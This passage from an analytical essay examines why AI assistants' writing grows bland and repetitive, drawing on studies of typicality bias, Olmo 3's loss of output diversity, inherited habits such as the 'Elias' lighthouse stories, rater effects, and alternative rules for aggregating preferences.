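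These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If each note is 40 tokens long, a bias of 0.57 on the average equals 0.014 on the total, so the exponent is about 1.14 and the plain note's share rises only from 50% to 52%. The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the base model, but developers normally do supervised fine-tuning first.

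The bias could still have a large effect when voices differ more in predictability. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability corresponds to about 0.35 points of score. If plain notes had that advantage over comic ones, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a plain note over a comic one by about 33. So the measured bias is large enough to narrow a model's voice, although the formula with α = 0.57 overstates the narrowing in the example.

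### Asking for several answers at once

The paper's title refers to a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever request it receives. The most typical response to a request for a range of jokes contains several different ones, so the user gets more than the single familiar joke that a request for one would produce.

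They tested the method on about ten models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and collected 30 answers to each request. The computed scores below measure how much answers differ in meaning, and the human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
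| Poems, computed diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, computed diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, computed diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The method increased computed diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but a plain list without probabilities achieved 59–89% of that gain. Human raters saw a clearer benefit from adding the probabilities for poems and stories, and almost none for jokes.

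Later work casts doubt on whether the probabilities help. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the method with asking for every answer the model could give. They measured the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the best possible total. With 50 answers to each open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain request and 8.7% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B scored 10.0% and 9.2%. When they put the instructions in a system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, the two methods did about equally well on those questions.

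In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that plain lists often beat all the earlier methods they tried. They suggest lists did better than in the original paper because the new study tuned the number of answers per list and collected up to 512 answers per request.

Getting variety this way can lower quality. Liu and colleagues found that answers got worse as a list went on. In *Creative Priming* (2026), an AI judge's quality score for GPT-5-nano fell from 90.6 when the prompt asked directly for one answer to 83.2 when it asked for unlikely answers with probabilities. The score for GPT-5.4 fell from 89.7 to 85.2. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had found little loss of quality in poems overall, though smaller models' poems did get somewhat worse.

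The success of lists shows that assistants can still write in voices they rarely use by default. Geng and colleagues extended the list method by having a model list options for each decision in a piece of writing, such as setting or narrator, and using a random number from outside the model to choose among them. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists instead, diversity on chat requests fell by half. The title of a related 2026 paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, summarises this weakness.

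None of this shows that typicality bias caused the narrowing. Asking for a list would also help if the narrowing came from majority votes, a small penalty weight or imitation of repetitive examples. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that their method increased diversity at every stage of post-training they tested, including after supervised fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned from any preferences.

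### Do readers prefer accessible writing?

An early experiment on poetry, published by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in 2024, gives more direct evidence about readers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis describes it in detail in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). Porter and Machery chose five poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Dickinson, Eliot and Plath. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and used the first five it produced.

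In one experiment, Smithsonian Magazine reports, 1,634 people each read ten poems and did slightly worse than chance at telling which were written by humans. In the other, according to Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. Those told that the poems were by AI gave lower ratings than those told they were by people, regardless of who had actually written them.

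Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems partly because they were more straightforward. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about AI poems. About 90% of participants read poetry no more than a few times a year.

Davis accepts this explanation but thinks the AI poems are much worse. He finds them banal and nearly uniform in form. Leaving aside one that copied Chaucer, 42 of the 49 AI poems were in four-line stanzas, and all but two used a simple alternating metre. He also points out that the human poems were unusually difficult, and suggests that Longfellow, Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have done better with the same readers.

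The study is therefore stronger evidence that readers prefer accessible writing than that they prefer typical writing. A poem by Kipling could be both accessible and distinctive. The average ratings also do not show how many readers shared the preference. Davis recalls an older experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards had students judge poems without knowing who wrote them. A sentimental ballad did well and a Donne sonnet did badly, while many students sneered at a poem by D. H. Lawrence and a minority praised it. Some readers evidently liked easy verse long before AI, and others disagreed with them.

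More recent studies have found similar preferences in plainer kinds of writing. In *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, a 2025 study, both native and second-language English speakers rated AI-written sentences slightly more acceptable than human-written ones. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, from 2026, is more useful here because it reports each rater's choices. Twenty-one raters compared AI-written and human-written titles for 50 medical papers and preferred the AI title in 61.8% of 1,049 judgments. Overall, sixteen raters preferred the AI titles and five preferred the human ones.

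Most of these raters therefore shared a preference for the AI titles before anyone combined their votes, as the shared-liking account requires, but nearly a quarter had the opposite preference. Medical titles also leave little room for a distinctive voice, and the raters may also have liked the AI titles because they were clearer or more informative.

Readers' attitudes to AI make it harder to compare raters' votes with later complaints about AI prose. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes research in which readers judged creative writing less favourably when they learned that AI had helped to write it. Some of the dislike of AI prose may therefore come from knowing its source. This dislike would not show up in the training votes, because a rater choosing between two AI answers has no reason to hold AI authorship against only one of them.

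### What happens to unusual habits

A liking for typical text explains blandness more easily than it explains conspicuous habits. Suppose people use a participial clause in one out of five places where it would fit, and a single plainer construction in the other four. If training applied the exponent of 6.7 from the earlier example to this choice, the clause would appear in only about one place in 10,000. But GPT-4o used such clauses at more than five times the human rate.

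Sharpening fits Reinhart and colleagues' findings that assistants avoid obscenities and that GPT-4o used relatively few passive verbs with no stated agent. If obscenities and these passives were already less common than the alternatives, a preference for typical text would make them rarer.

The account partly answers the problem of excess, because even the most common choice can be fairly uncommon. Suppose a sentence could continue with any of 21 words, and the starting model, like people, chooses one of them 10% of the time and each of the others 4.5% of the time. With the same exponent, the leading word's share rises to 91%. This could help explain why models so often compare time to a river, if that is the most common of many comparisons.

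GPT-4o's use of "tapestry" is harder to explain by a shared liking for familiar prose. The model used the word often even in genres where people hardly ever do, so the word probably wasn't the leading choice there. The study of reading difficulty that Reinhart cites also found more unusual word sequences in AI texts than in human ones, whereas sharpening a model of human prose should produce fewer.

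Some stock patterns have a more specific source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites typicality bias as a root cause of diversity collapse, but it also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A general liking for familiar prose would not explain that particular name and setting.

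Not every model becomes too narrow, either. Skobelev and colleagues found that, depending on the model and the dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human answers they are meant to match. Typicality bias may push every model toward narrower outputs, but other parts of training can evidently outweigh it.

### Training on one rater at a time

The two accounts predict different results when each assistant is trained on one person's choices. If raters share a liking for familiar prose, most of these assistants should already be bland. If blandness comes from merging opposed tastes, most of them should have a distinctive voice, and blandness should appear only when developers pool different people's choices.

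In the first population from the section on voting rules, 85 of the 100 raters like either the ornate or the comic note best. With strong enough optimization, 100 assistants each trained on one rater's votes would include 85 with a distinctive voice, while a single assistant trained on the pooled votes would mostly write plain notes. Under the shared-liking account, most of the 100 assistants would write plain notes, and pooling would change little. The rater who adores boiled socks could exist under either account, but she would be unusual under the shared-liking one.

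This test would require many comparisons from each rater across different requests. The pooled model and each rater's model would need to be trained on the same number of comparisons, because a reward model with too little data may score voices almost at random. All the models should also have the same starting model and penalty weight, and the penalty should be weak enough that the starting model's habits don't determine the result. None of the studies of typicality bias described here trained separate assistants on individual raters' choices.

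The results may well fall between the two predictions, because a rater can slightly prefer familiar text and also have a strong taste of their own. Suppose familiarity gives the plain note a 0.4-point advantage with every rater. Half the raters love ornament and give the ornate note an extra point, while the other half dislike it and take a point away. The ornate note then leads by 0.6 points in the first group and trails by 1.4 in the second.

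At β = 0.1, with both notes equally likely at the start, an assistant trained on one ornament-lover's choices would write ornate notes more than 99% of the time. If developers trained a separate assistant for each rater, half the raters would get the ornate one they prefer. When developers pool everyone's choices instead, the opposed tastes largely cancel out and the shared liking for familiar prose remains. That liking raises the plain note's share of the votes from half to about 58%. After training on those votes, the assistant writes the plain note 96% of the time.

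## Causes that involve no vote among raters

The argument about blandness and the account based on familiar prose both begin with people comparing answers. But assistants also imitate example replies, follow their makers' policies and learn the tastes of the particular raters a company hires. None of these influences requires merging opposed preferences, and some would operate even if a company employed one rater or none. Each might explain why answers resemble one another, why they share particular habits, or both.

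### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

To find out when a model's answers become less varied, researchers need copies of it from every stage of training. Most companies release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI published the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models and their training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each. They tested them on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and questions about values, most with about 500 prompts. They collected 16 answers to each prompt from every version and used software to score how much the answers differed in meaning.

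The three lines of versions start from the same base model. Think models reason at length before answering, and their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly and were trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. For the third line, RL-Zero, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

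The table shows how much variety each stage removed or restored, as a share of the base model's variety across all tasks. It also gives the effective number of different stories among 16 answers to the same story prompt. This number is 1 if all 16 are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common.

| Stage | Think, change in variety | Instruct, change in variety | Think, different stories | Instruct, different stories |
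|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| DPO | −4% | −23% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The largest loss in both lines came from supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which the model only imitates example replies and nobody compares two answers. For stories, this stage accounts for 93% of the total loss in Think and 86% in Instruct.

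The figures for DPO understate how much variety it can remove, because it came second and Think had little left to lose by then. Instruct had more, and DPO removed over a third of it. But these losses are poor evidence that merging human tastes reduces variety, because models largely built or judged the preference pairs. Think's roughly 200,000 pairs came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and counts the stronger model's as the winner. Instruct's roughly 260,000 pairs included some judged by GPT models. Human votes could have influenced such pairs only indirectly, through the earlier training of the models that wrote or judged them.

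RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and nearly all of it on stories. But an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so this training did little to improve them. The same judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Most of that improvement also came with supervised fine-tuning, after which the rates were already 97% for Think and 93% for Instruct. Someone who wants one good story is therefore better off with a finished model, even though its range is narrower.

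Some of the base model's variety was probably worthless. Its stories scored 0.23 for varied wording, compared with 0.80 for the finished Think model, which suggests that the base model's stories were often repetitive. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers and how much from narrowing among the correct ones. On a task that required following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted. On one programming test, under 10% remained. They could not do the same for stories, because no test marks a story as correct.

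A study of one 7-billion-parameter family cannot show what happens in a much larger commercial model, whose maker may use far more human comparisons. No training run changed only the data. For example, Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model and restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. The scores measure similarity of meaning, so they provide evidence about sameness but little about tone or habits such as the corrective contrast.

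Other model families also narrow between the base model and the assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared the two in Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on three collections of fiction. In all nine comparisons, the assistants' themes varied less and their stories carried less emotion, while changes in style were less consistent. The comparison cannot separate the effects of imitation from those of preference training because it includes only the first and last versions of each model.

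### Copying other models

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the mix of replies in its examples. Suppose the examples come from an assistant that already writes the plain note to Sam 96% of the time. A model that copies the assistant perfectly will do the same, although nobody involved in that model's training has expressed a preference for the plain note.

Copying can also lose rare voices. If the teacher writes a comic note once in 500 answers, a set of 500 of its answers has a 37% chance of containing none. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites several studies in which student models inherited and amplified their teachers' lack of variety. It also describes how unusual outputs gradually disappear when models are repeatedly trained on model-written text.

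Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to use more than one or two teachers. This should help only as far as the teachers differ. Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models give similar answers to open-ended requests, and they warn that developers may overestimate the variety they gain by combining several models' outputs.

Unlike most of the other causes, copying can explain both sameness and particular habits, since a student model learns its teacher's frequent phrases along with its narrow range. It could also spread these habits between companies. All 13 models in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) overused "However" at the start of sentences, at more than four times the baseline rate on average, and seven used "delve into" more than 11 times as often as the baseline. Shared habits like these could come from either copying or similar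 raters.

Copying cannot explain the first teacher's style. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human comparisons before most of today's training examples existed. Merged human preferences may therefore have shaped the early assistants, whose style then spread to models trained without human votes. The Olmo 3 results would then be compatible with the aggregation argument, but the votes would have been cast years earlier and for a different model. Researchers could test the copying explanation by fine-tuning a base model on replies from many human writers who had not used AI. If its answers narrowed just as much, copying assistants could not be the main cause.

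Some habits may come from the web text used for pretraining. Boggia suggests that models learned the corrective contrast partly from advertising copy, motivational posts and product pages, though he thinks human feedback was probably decisive. Web text alone is an unlikely explanation, because Reinhart and colleagues found that base models use most features of grammar and rhetoric at close to human rates. Assistant training could still favour a sales style that the base model learned but seldom used.

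### The lighthouse keeper

Researchers have searched an assistant's training data for the source of one set of habits. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving simple requests such as "Tell me a story" to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper and clockmaker. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse.

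Published fiction cannot explain this. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels and 4.0 times per million in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The rate was higher in the stories in its later training data, at 52.7, but still far below the models' rate. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words.

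Hamilton and Mimno are more cautious about these stories than *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, which treats them as the source of the pattern. They think the stories had a disproportionate influence, but that their frequency cannot explain why the pattern became so dominant.

The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This increase might mean that preference training makes the model write about lighthouses more, but the researchers counted only the winning story in each preference pair. If the losing stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not train the model to mention them more.

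A small share of the data could still be enough. If a model began by using one of these words in 4% of its stories, and those stories won 63% of comparisons with stories that lacked it, training at β = 0.1 would raise their share to about 90%. The starting share may also have been higher for the requests in this study, because much of the training fiction was fan fiction about existing characters, which a model is unlikely to write when asked only for "a story".

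Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, and towards the safest stories. A kindly lighthouse keeper is something like a compromise answer, because few readers would object to him. But a company's content rules could produce him even if all its raters had the same taste. Those rules would explain why the stories are harmless, but not why Elias keeps a lighthouse rather than doing some other harmless job.

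Which names a model favours in fiction may be partly accidental. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested ways to stop 20 models from reusing names in four languages. When researchers banned the usual names, the models began to repeat new ones. The favourites also differed between models and languages. The repetition therefore doesn't seem to depend on particular names, and small differences in the data may determine which ones a model repeats.

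### Whether AI judges reward predictable stories

If the training that narrows a model's writing also makes the model prefer predictable writing, AI judges could pass that preference on to the models they help train.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version of each model wrote short stories and then acted as a judge. The paper measured predictability by how much probability the other family's base model gave to each successive token. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr's stories were 25% less surprising per token than its base model's, and OLMo-2's were 9% less. DPO brought no further drop on this measure, though it did make each family's stories more predictable to that family's own finished model.

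The same models hardly changed as judges. Each version compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and picked the better story in each. In the main estimates, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's. These estimates are uncertain because the study used only ten prompts. The increase could be as large as 2.7 points for a typical pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

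This is evidence against a strong loop in which AI judges make each generation more predictable. It doesn't rule out a weak one, because training can greatly enlarge a small preference. OLMo-2's base model also leaned slightly towards predictable stories before any assistant training. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so the judges may have responded to something other than predictability.

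Training made the judges' choices depend more on a story's length and on which story appeared first. It also made their answers to "Which is more creative?" unreliable. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose a story with its words shuffled at random over the original 87% of the time. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity could end up rewarding nonsense.

In a follow-up that complicates the typicality bias account, Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of Zephyr's stories without knowing which story in each pair was less predictable. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. In one, a character asked why a map didn't show a river that had not existed for centuries. Raters who seem to like familiar prose may sometimes be rejecting unusual prose that makes no sense, particularly when a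 small model wrote it.

### Who the raters are

In 2024, many readers noticed that ChatGPT often used the word "delve". One popular theory was that companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused in scientific writing and looked for them in samples of English from different countries. They found no sign that these words were especially common in any variety of English, though most of the samples contained only about a million words.

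They then asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without these words. The participants showed no clear preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence. Some participants may already have associated the word with AI.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) describes a later, larger experiment. Juzek and Ward first compared the base and assistant versions of a small Llama 3.2 model to find the words that assistant training had made more common. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. Each participant compared pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content but contained different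 numbers of these words.

After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the assistant's words. If raters really have this preference, the favoured version would make up 72% of the output after training at β = 0.1. But the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point lead over an even split could easily be due to chance.

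The result for "nuanced" also conflicts with the simplest version of the theory. Participants chose the abstract with more of the assistant's words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Readers may therefore have disliked the word whose use training had increased most, though by 2025 they may have learned to recognise it as a sign of AI.

If how raters are recruited matters, it would mainly explain particular habits of the assistants. Raters might share a taste because of their age, education or dialect, and companies that hire from the same places would end up with similar assistants. This differs from compromise between factions, because the raters could all agree and users could still dislike the result. A fairer way to combine votes would not help those users, since no rater would share their taste.

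### Instructions, pay and neutrality

The written instructions that raters follow could also create a habit that none of them likes much. If the instructions ask for honesty, for example, a rater may favour an answer that carefully explains what it does not claim. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that models in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, used "rather than" more when instructed to be honest than when instructed to be helpful. This support is indirect because the instructions were for the models, so the comparison doesn't show how raters respond to similar guidance.

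Instructions like this could explain particular habits and why different companies' assistants share them, since many developers' criteria go back to the same 2021 aim of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant. The habit of corrective phrasing remains strong in current models. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra used it at roughly 12 times the human rate.

Lambert's Interconnects essay on mediocre AI writing lists several other causes, including enforced neutrality. Companies train assistants to stay neutral on sensitive subjects and avoid strong opinions, while Lambert thinks the best writing takes a clear position. Neutrality would explain blandness directly, and a company could impose it with a single rule. It also fits the evidence that assistants use fewer personal pronouns and write less emotional fiction. But cancelling dinner with Sam is not a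 sensitive subject, so caution about politics would have to spread to ordinary messages. Neutrality also doesn't explain why models overuse participial clauses.

Another cause is reading speed. Lambert argues that good writing often takes longer to read, and that most people who use ChatGPT want information quickly. They might prefer the plain note even if they would enjoy the ornate one in a novel. This could explain both the impersonal prose and the heavy use of headings and lists, which are easy to skim. It fits less well with the long answers that raters tend to prefer, or with the dense, noun-heavy sentences that Reinhart and colleagues measured.

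Pay may make raters hurry too. Lambert notes that companies often pay them for each item, so a rater who spends time on a rich or complex answer earns less per hour. That would favour simple prose. Juzek and Ward, however, suggest that hurried raters take words such as "intricate" as a sign of quality because the words are quicker to notice than the content. Haste could therefore make prose plainer in some ways and more ornate in others, which resembles what assistants write. No one has tested either suggestion directly. Researchers could do so by paying some raters by the hour and others by the item, then comparing their choices on the same pairs of answers.

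### Why companies leave the style alone

Lambert also argues that companies have little commercial reason to improve their assistants' prose. Mathematics and programming bring in more money, and no company wants to sacrifice them for slightly better writing. He cites GPT-4.5, which wrote somewhat better prose than other models, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and uneconomic.

A weak incentive to improve writing explains why a style persists, but not why assistants acquired it. A company that cared only about programming would have kept an assistant that made odd jokes, provided its code worked. Some incentive does exist, since the model that Every reviewed in 2026 was built specifically to fix AI writing.

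Commercial pressure can also reintroduce votes after training. Developers usually produce several versions of a model and choose one to release, partly by its scores on public tests. One such test, LMArena, ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A company that releases the version with the highest LMArena score is following the combined preferences of thousands of voters, even if it used no human comparisons to train the model. Lambert reports that many of his colleagues on Olmo thought versions with lower scores on LMArena and another public test, AlpacaEval, suited their needs better.

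## Rules that still serve everyone one policy

If a company concludes that merging votes is making its assistant bland but still wants to offer everyone the same trained model, or policy, it could change what it records from raters or how it combines their votes. Researchers have proposed several such changes, mostly to treat minorities more fairly or raise average satisfaction.

The table applies them to the three populations from the section on voting rules, where A is the ornate note to Sam, B the plain one and C the comic one. Here each rule must pick a single note. Where a rule depends on how much readers like each note, a favourite is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0.

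| Rule | 45 rank A, B, C; 40 rank C, B, A; 15 rank B, A, C | 55 rank A, B, C; 45 rank C, B, A | 55 rank A, B, C; 45 rank B, C, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels from large panels | B | A | A |
| Bradley-Terry on every vote | B | A | B |
| Highest average value | B | A | B |
| Maximal lottery | B | A | A |
| Distributional reward, judged by its low end | B | B | B |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B | B | B |
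| Readers' values multiplied together | B | B | B |

The last three rules avoid answers that some readers strongly dislike. They choose the plain note even in the middle population, where 55 raters love ornament, 45 love jokes and nobody likes plain notes best. Rules that treat people more fairly can therefore produce blander prose.

### Keeping every vote

The simplest change is to treat each rater's vote as a separate training example instead of reducing the votes to a majority label. This avoids the extra sharpening that majority labels add during training.

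Training reward models on every vote instead of majority labels seems to lower accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues checked both kinds of model against individual raters' choices. The models trained on every vote matched those choices 64.8% of the time on MultiPref and 67.8% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for those trained on majority labels.

But the reward model still ranks answers by Borda score, so a compromise can still win. In the last population, keeping every vote even makes the plain note win instead of the ornate one. Majority labels from panels of five or fewer would already favour the plain note there, so for most developers, keeping every vote would only increase its lead.

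Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average value if readers' opinions vary in the same way around every answer's average. Distinctive prose is likely to violate this condition, because readers probably disagree more about a phrase like "a boiled sock" than about "Something has come up."

### Recording the spread of opinion

Because a single score can't show how divisive an answer is, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The chance of a rater choosing A over B is then

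Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large gap into nearly 100%. A wide spread pulls the result towards 50%. The model therefore learns a wide spread for answers whose contests are closer than their means would suggest. Careless voting can have the same effect, so a wide spread doesn't prove that tastes are opposed.

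Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also using raters' reports of ties and of slight or significant preferences. Given one divisive pair and one agreed pair, their model identified the divisive one 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. Bradley-Terry models trained on every vote did worse than chance, at 43.8% and 48.9%, as did two much larger public reward models on MultiPref. A model that predicted how raters would spread their ratings from 1 to 5 reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2, but both models that beat chance still missed much of the disagreement.

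The effect on prose depends on how developers use the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious approach, scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. On requests designed to trick an assistant, one distributional model ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time using average scores, but only 13.4% using the low end. It remained just as accurate at recognising helpful answers.

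This caution makes sense for safety, but it would penalise every divisive voice if applied to style. In the population with two opposed camps, the ornate note has an average value of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.50, while the plain note is worth 0.50 to everyone. Subtracting slightly more than a tenth of each note's standard deviation from its average puts the plain note first.

A bonus for disagreement would do the opposite. In the population with three camps, where the plain note has the highest average, adding a fifth of each note's standard deviation to its average would put the ornate note first. Recording the spread therefore protects distinctive prose only if developers don't count it against an answer.

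Developers could also leave divisive pairs out of training, an option that Zhang and colleagues mention. The assistant would then keep more of the voices it had before preference training, but that might not help much, since the Olmo 3 models had already lost most of their variety by that stage. Neither team measured the prose of an assistant trained this way, and their figures cover only which answers reward models score higher.

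### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) judges an assistant by how well it serves its least satisfied group. The method first sorts raters into groups, using several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's choices, then retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. This requires a record of which choices came from the same rater.

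The second stage trains the assistant. Each step finds the group whose reward model scores the assistant's current answers lowest on average, then adjusts the assistant to raise that score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If the assistant must settle on one note, this rule picks B in all three populations, because B is the only note that nobody ranks last. The size of the groups makes no difference. If 99 raters ranked the notes A, B, C and one ranked them C, B, A, the rule would still choose B, the plain note.

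An assistant can also vary its answers, which can serve the worst-off group better when readers find the compromise unsatisfying. Suppose a second choice is worth only 0.2. With two opposed camps, always writing the plain note gives everyone 0.2, while writing ornate and comic notes equally often gives each camp an average of 0.5. With three camps, the best policy is to write each note a third of the time, which gives every camp 0.4. But if a second choice is worth more than half as much as a favourite, the rule favours blandness over distinctive voices, and the best policy in both populations is to write only plain notes.

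Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small early language model, which they trained to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of raters preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about positivity, so one review could please both groups. That isn't possible when some people love ornament in a note and others hate it.

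Their larger experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, is closer to a test of style. GPT-4 played the raters in three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes:

- answers simple enough for a child or fit only for a specialist
- concise or very informative answers
- witty, friendly answers or unfriendly ones

The sorting step placed every simulated rater in the right group within four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu 2. The table shows how often each trained model won according to the group that was the minority when group sizes were unequal.

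| Group | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, outnumbered 10 to 1 | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist answers | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Very informative answers | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly answers | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

The middle column supports the claim that ordinary training neglects minority tastes. The reward models show the same problem. Their accuracy for the group that wanted specialist answers fell from 70.4% when the two groups were the same size to 42.0% when the other group was ten times as large.

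The training data for the worst-off rule came from equal numbers of both groups, so the fair comparison is with the first column, which it beats by two to eight percentage points. With only 50 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The other groups' win rates were also slightly higher under the worst-off rule than with one reward model and equal groups, so helping one group did not visibly hurt the other. But these rates don't show whether the model alternated between witty and unfriendly answers or settled on a tone in between, which is what matters for blandness.

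Deciding which group is worst off also requires a common scale. If developers added ten points to every score in one group's reward model, the model would fit that group's votes equally well, but the group would look satisfied whatever the assistant wrote. How one group's scores compare with another's can't be determined from votes alone, so developers must decide.

### Multiplying readers' values

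Nash welfare is a less extreme way to favour people whom an answer serves badly. It multiplies the answer's value to each reader instead of adding the values up. In the earlier example from Halpern and colleagues, it ranks an answer worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half of readers and 1 to the rest, although their sums are equal.

The plain note wins in all three populations because every other note is some reader's last choice. A last choice has a value of 0, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. This result depends on that value being exactly 0. If a last choice is worth 0.1, the plain note wins in the population with two opposed camps only when a second choice is worth more than about 0.35. Otherwise the ornate note wins, because Nash welfare, unlike the worst-off rule, takes the size of each camp into account.

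As with the worst-off rule, letting the assistant vary its answers can change the result. Suppose again that last choices are worth 0, and that second choices are worth less than half as much as favourites. Multiplying readers' average values then favours an assistant that writes ornate notes 55% of the time and comic notes 45% of the time, matching the sizes of the two camps. The blandness here comes from combining a fairness rule with the requirement to choose one answer.

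Halpern and colleagues also point out that one comparison per rater isn't enough to determine which answer has the higher product. Developers would need richer data, such as the two comparisons per rater described in the section on taste. Their discussion is theoretical, with no experiment on a language model.

### Following the majority

Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed, assign probabilities to the answers instead of choosing a single winner. If two assistants each draw an answer at random using their own probabilities, and a random rater picks the better one, an assistant using a maximal lottery will lose no more than half of the time, whatever probabilities the other uses.

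If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. The plain note does so in the population with three camps, and the ornate note does so in the other two. Even a large minority can therefore get nothing. The 45 raters who love comic notes never get one, because the other 55 love ornate notes. When majorities among three answers form a cycle with equal margins, the lottery gives each answer a third of the time.

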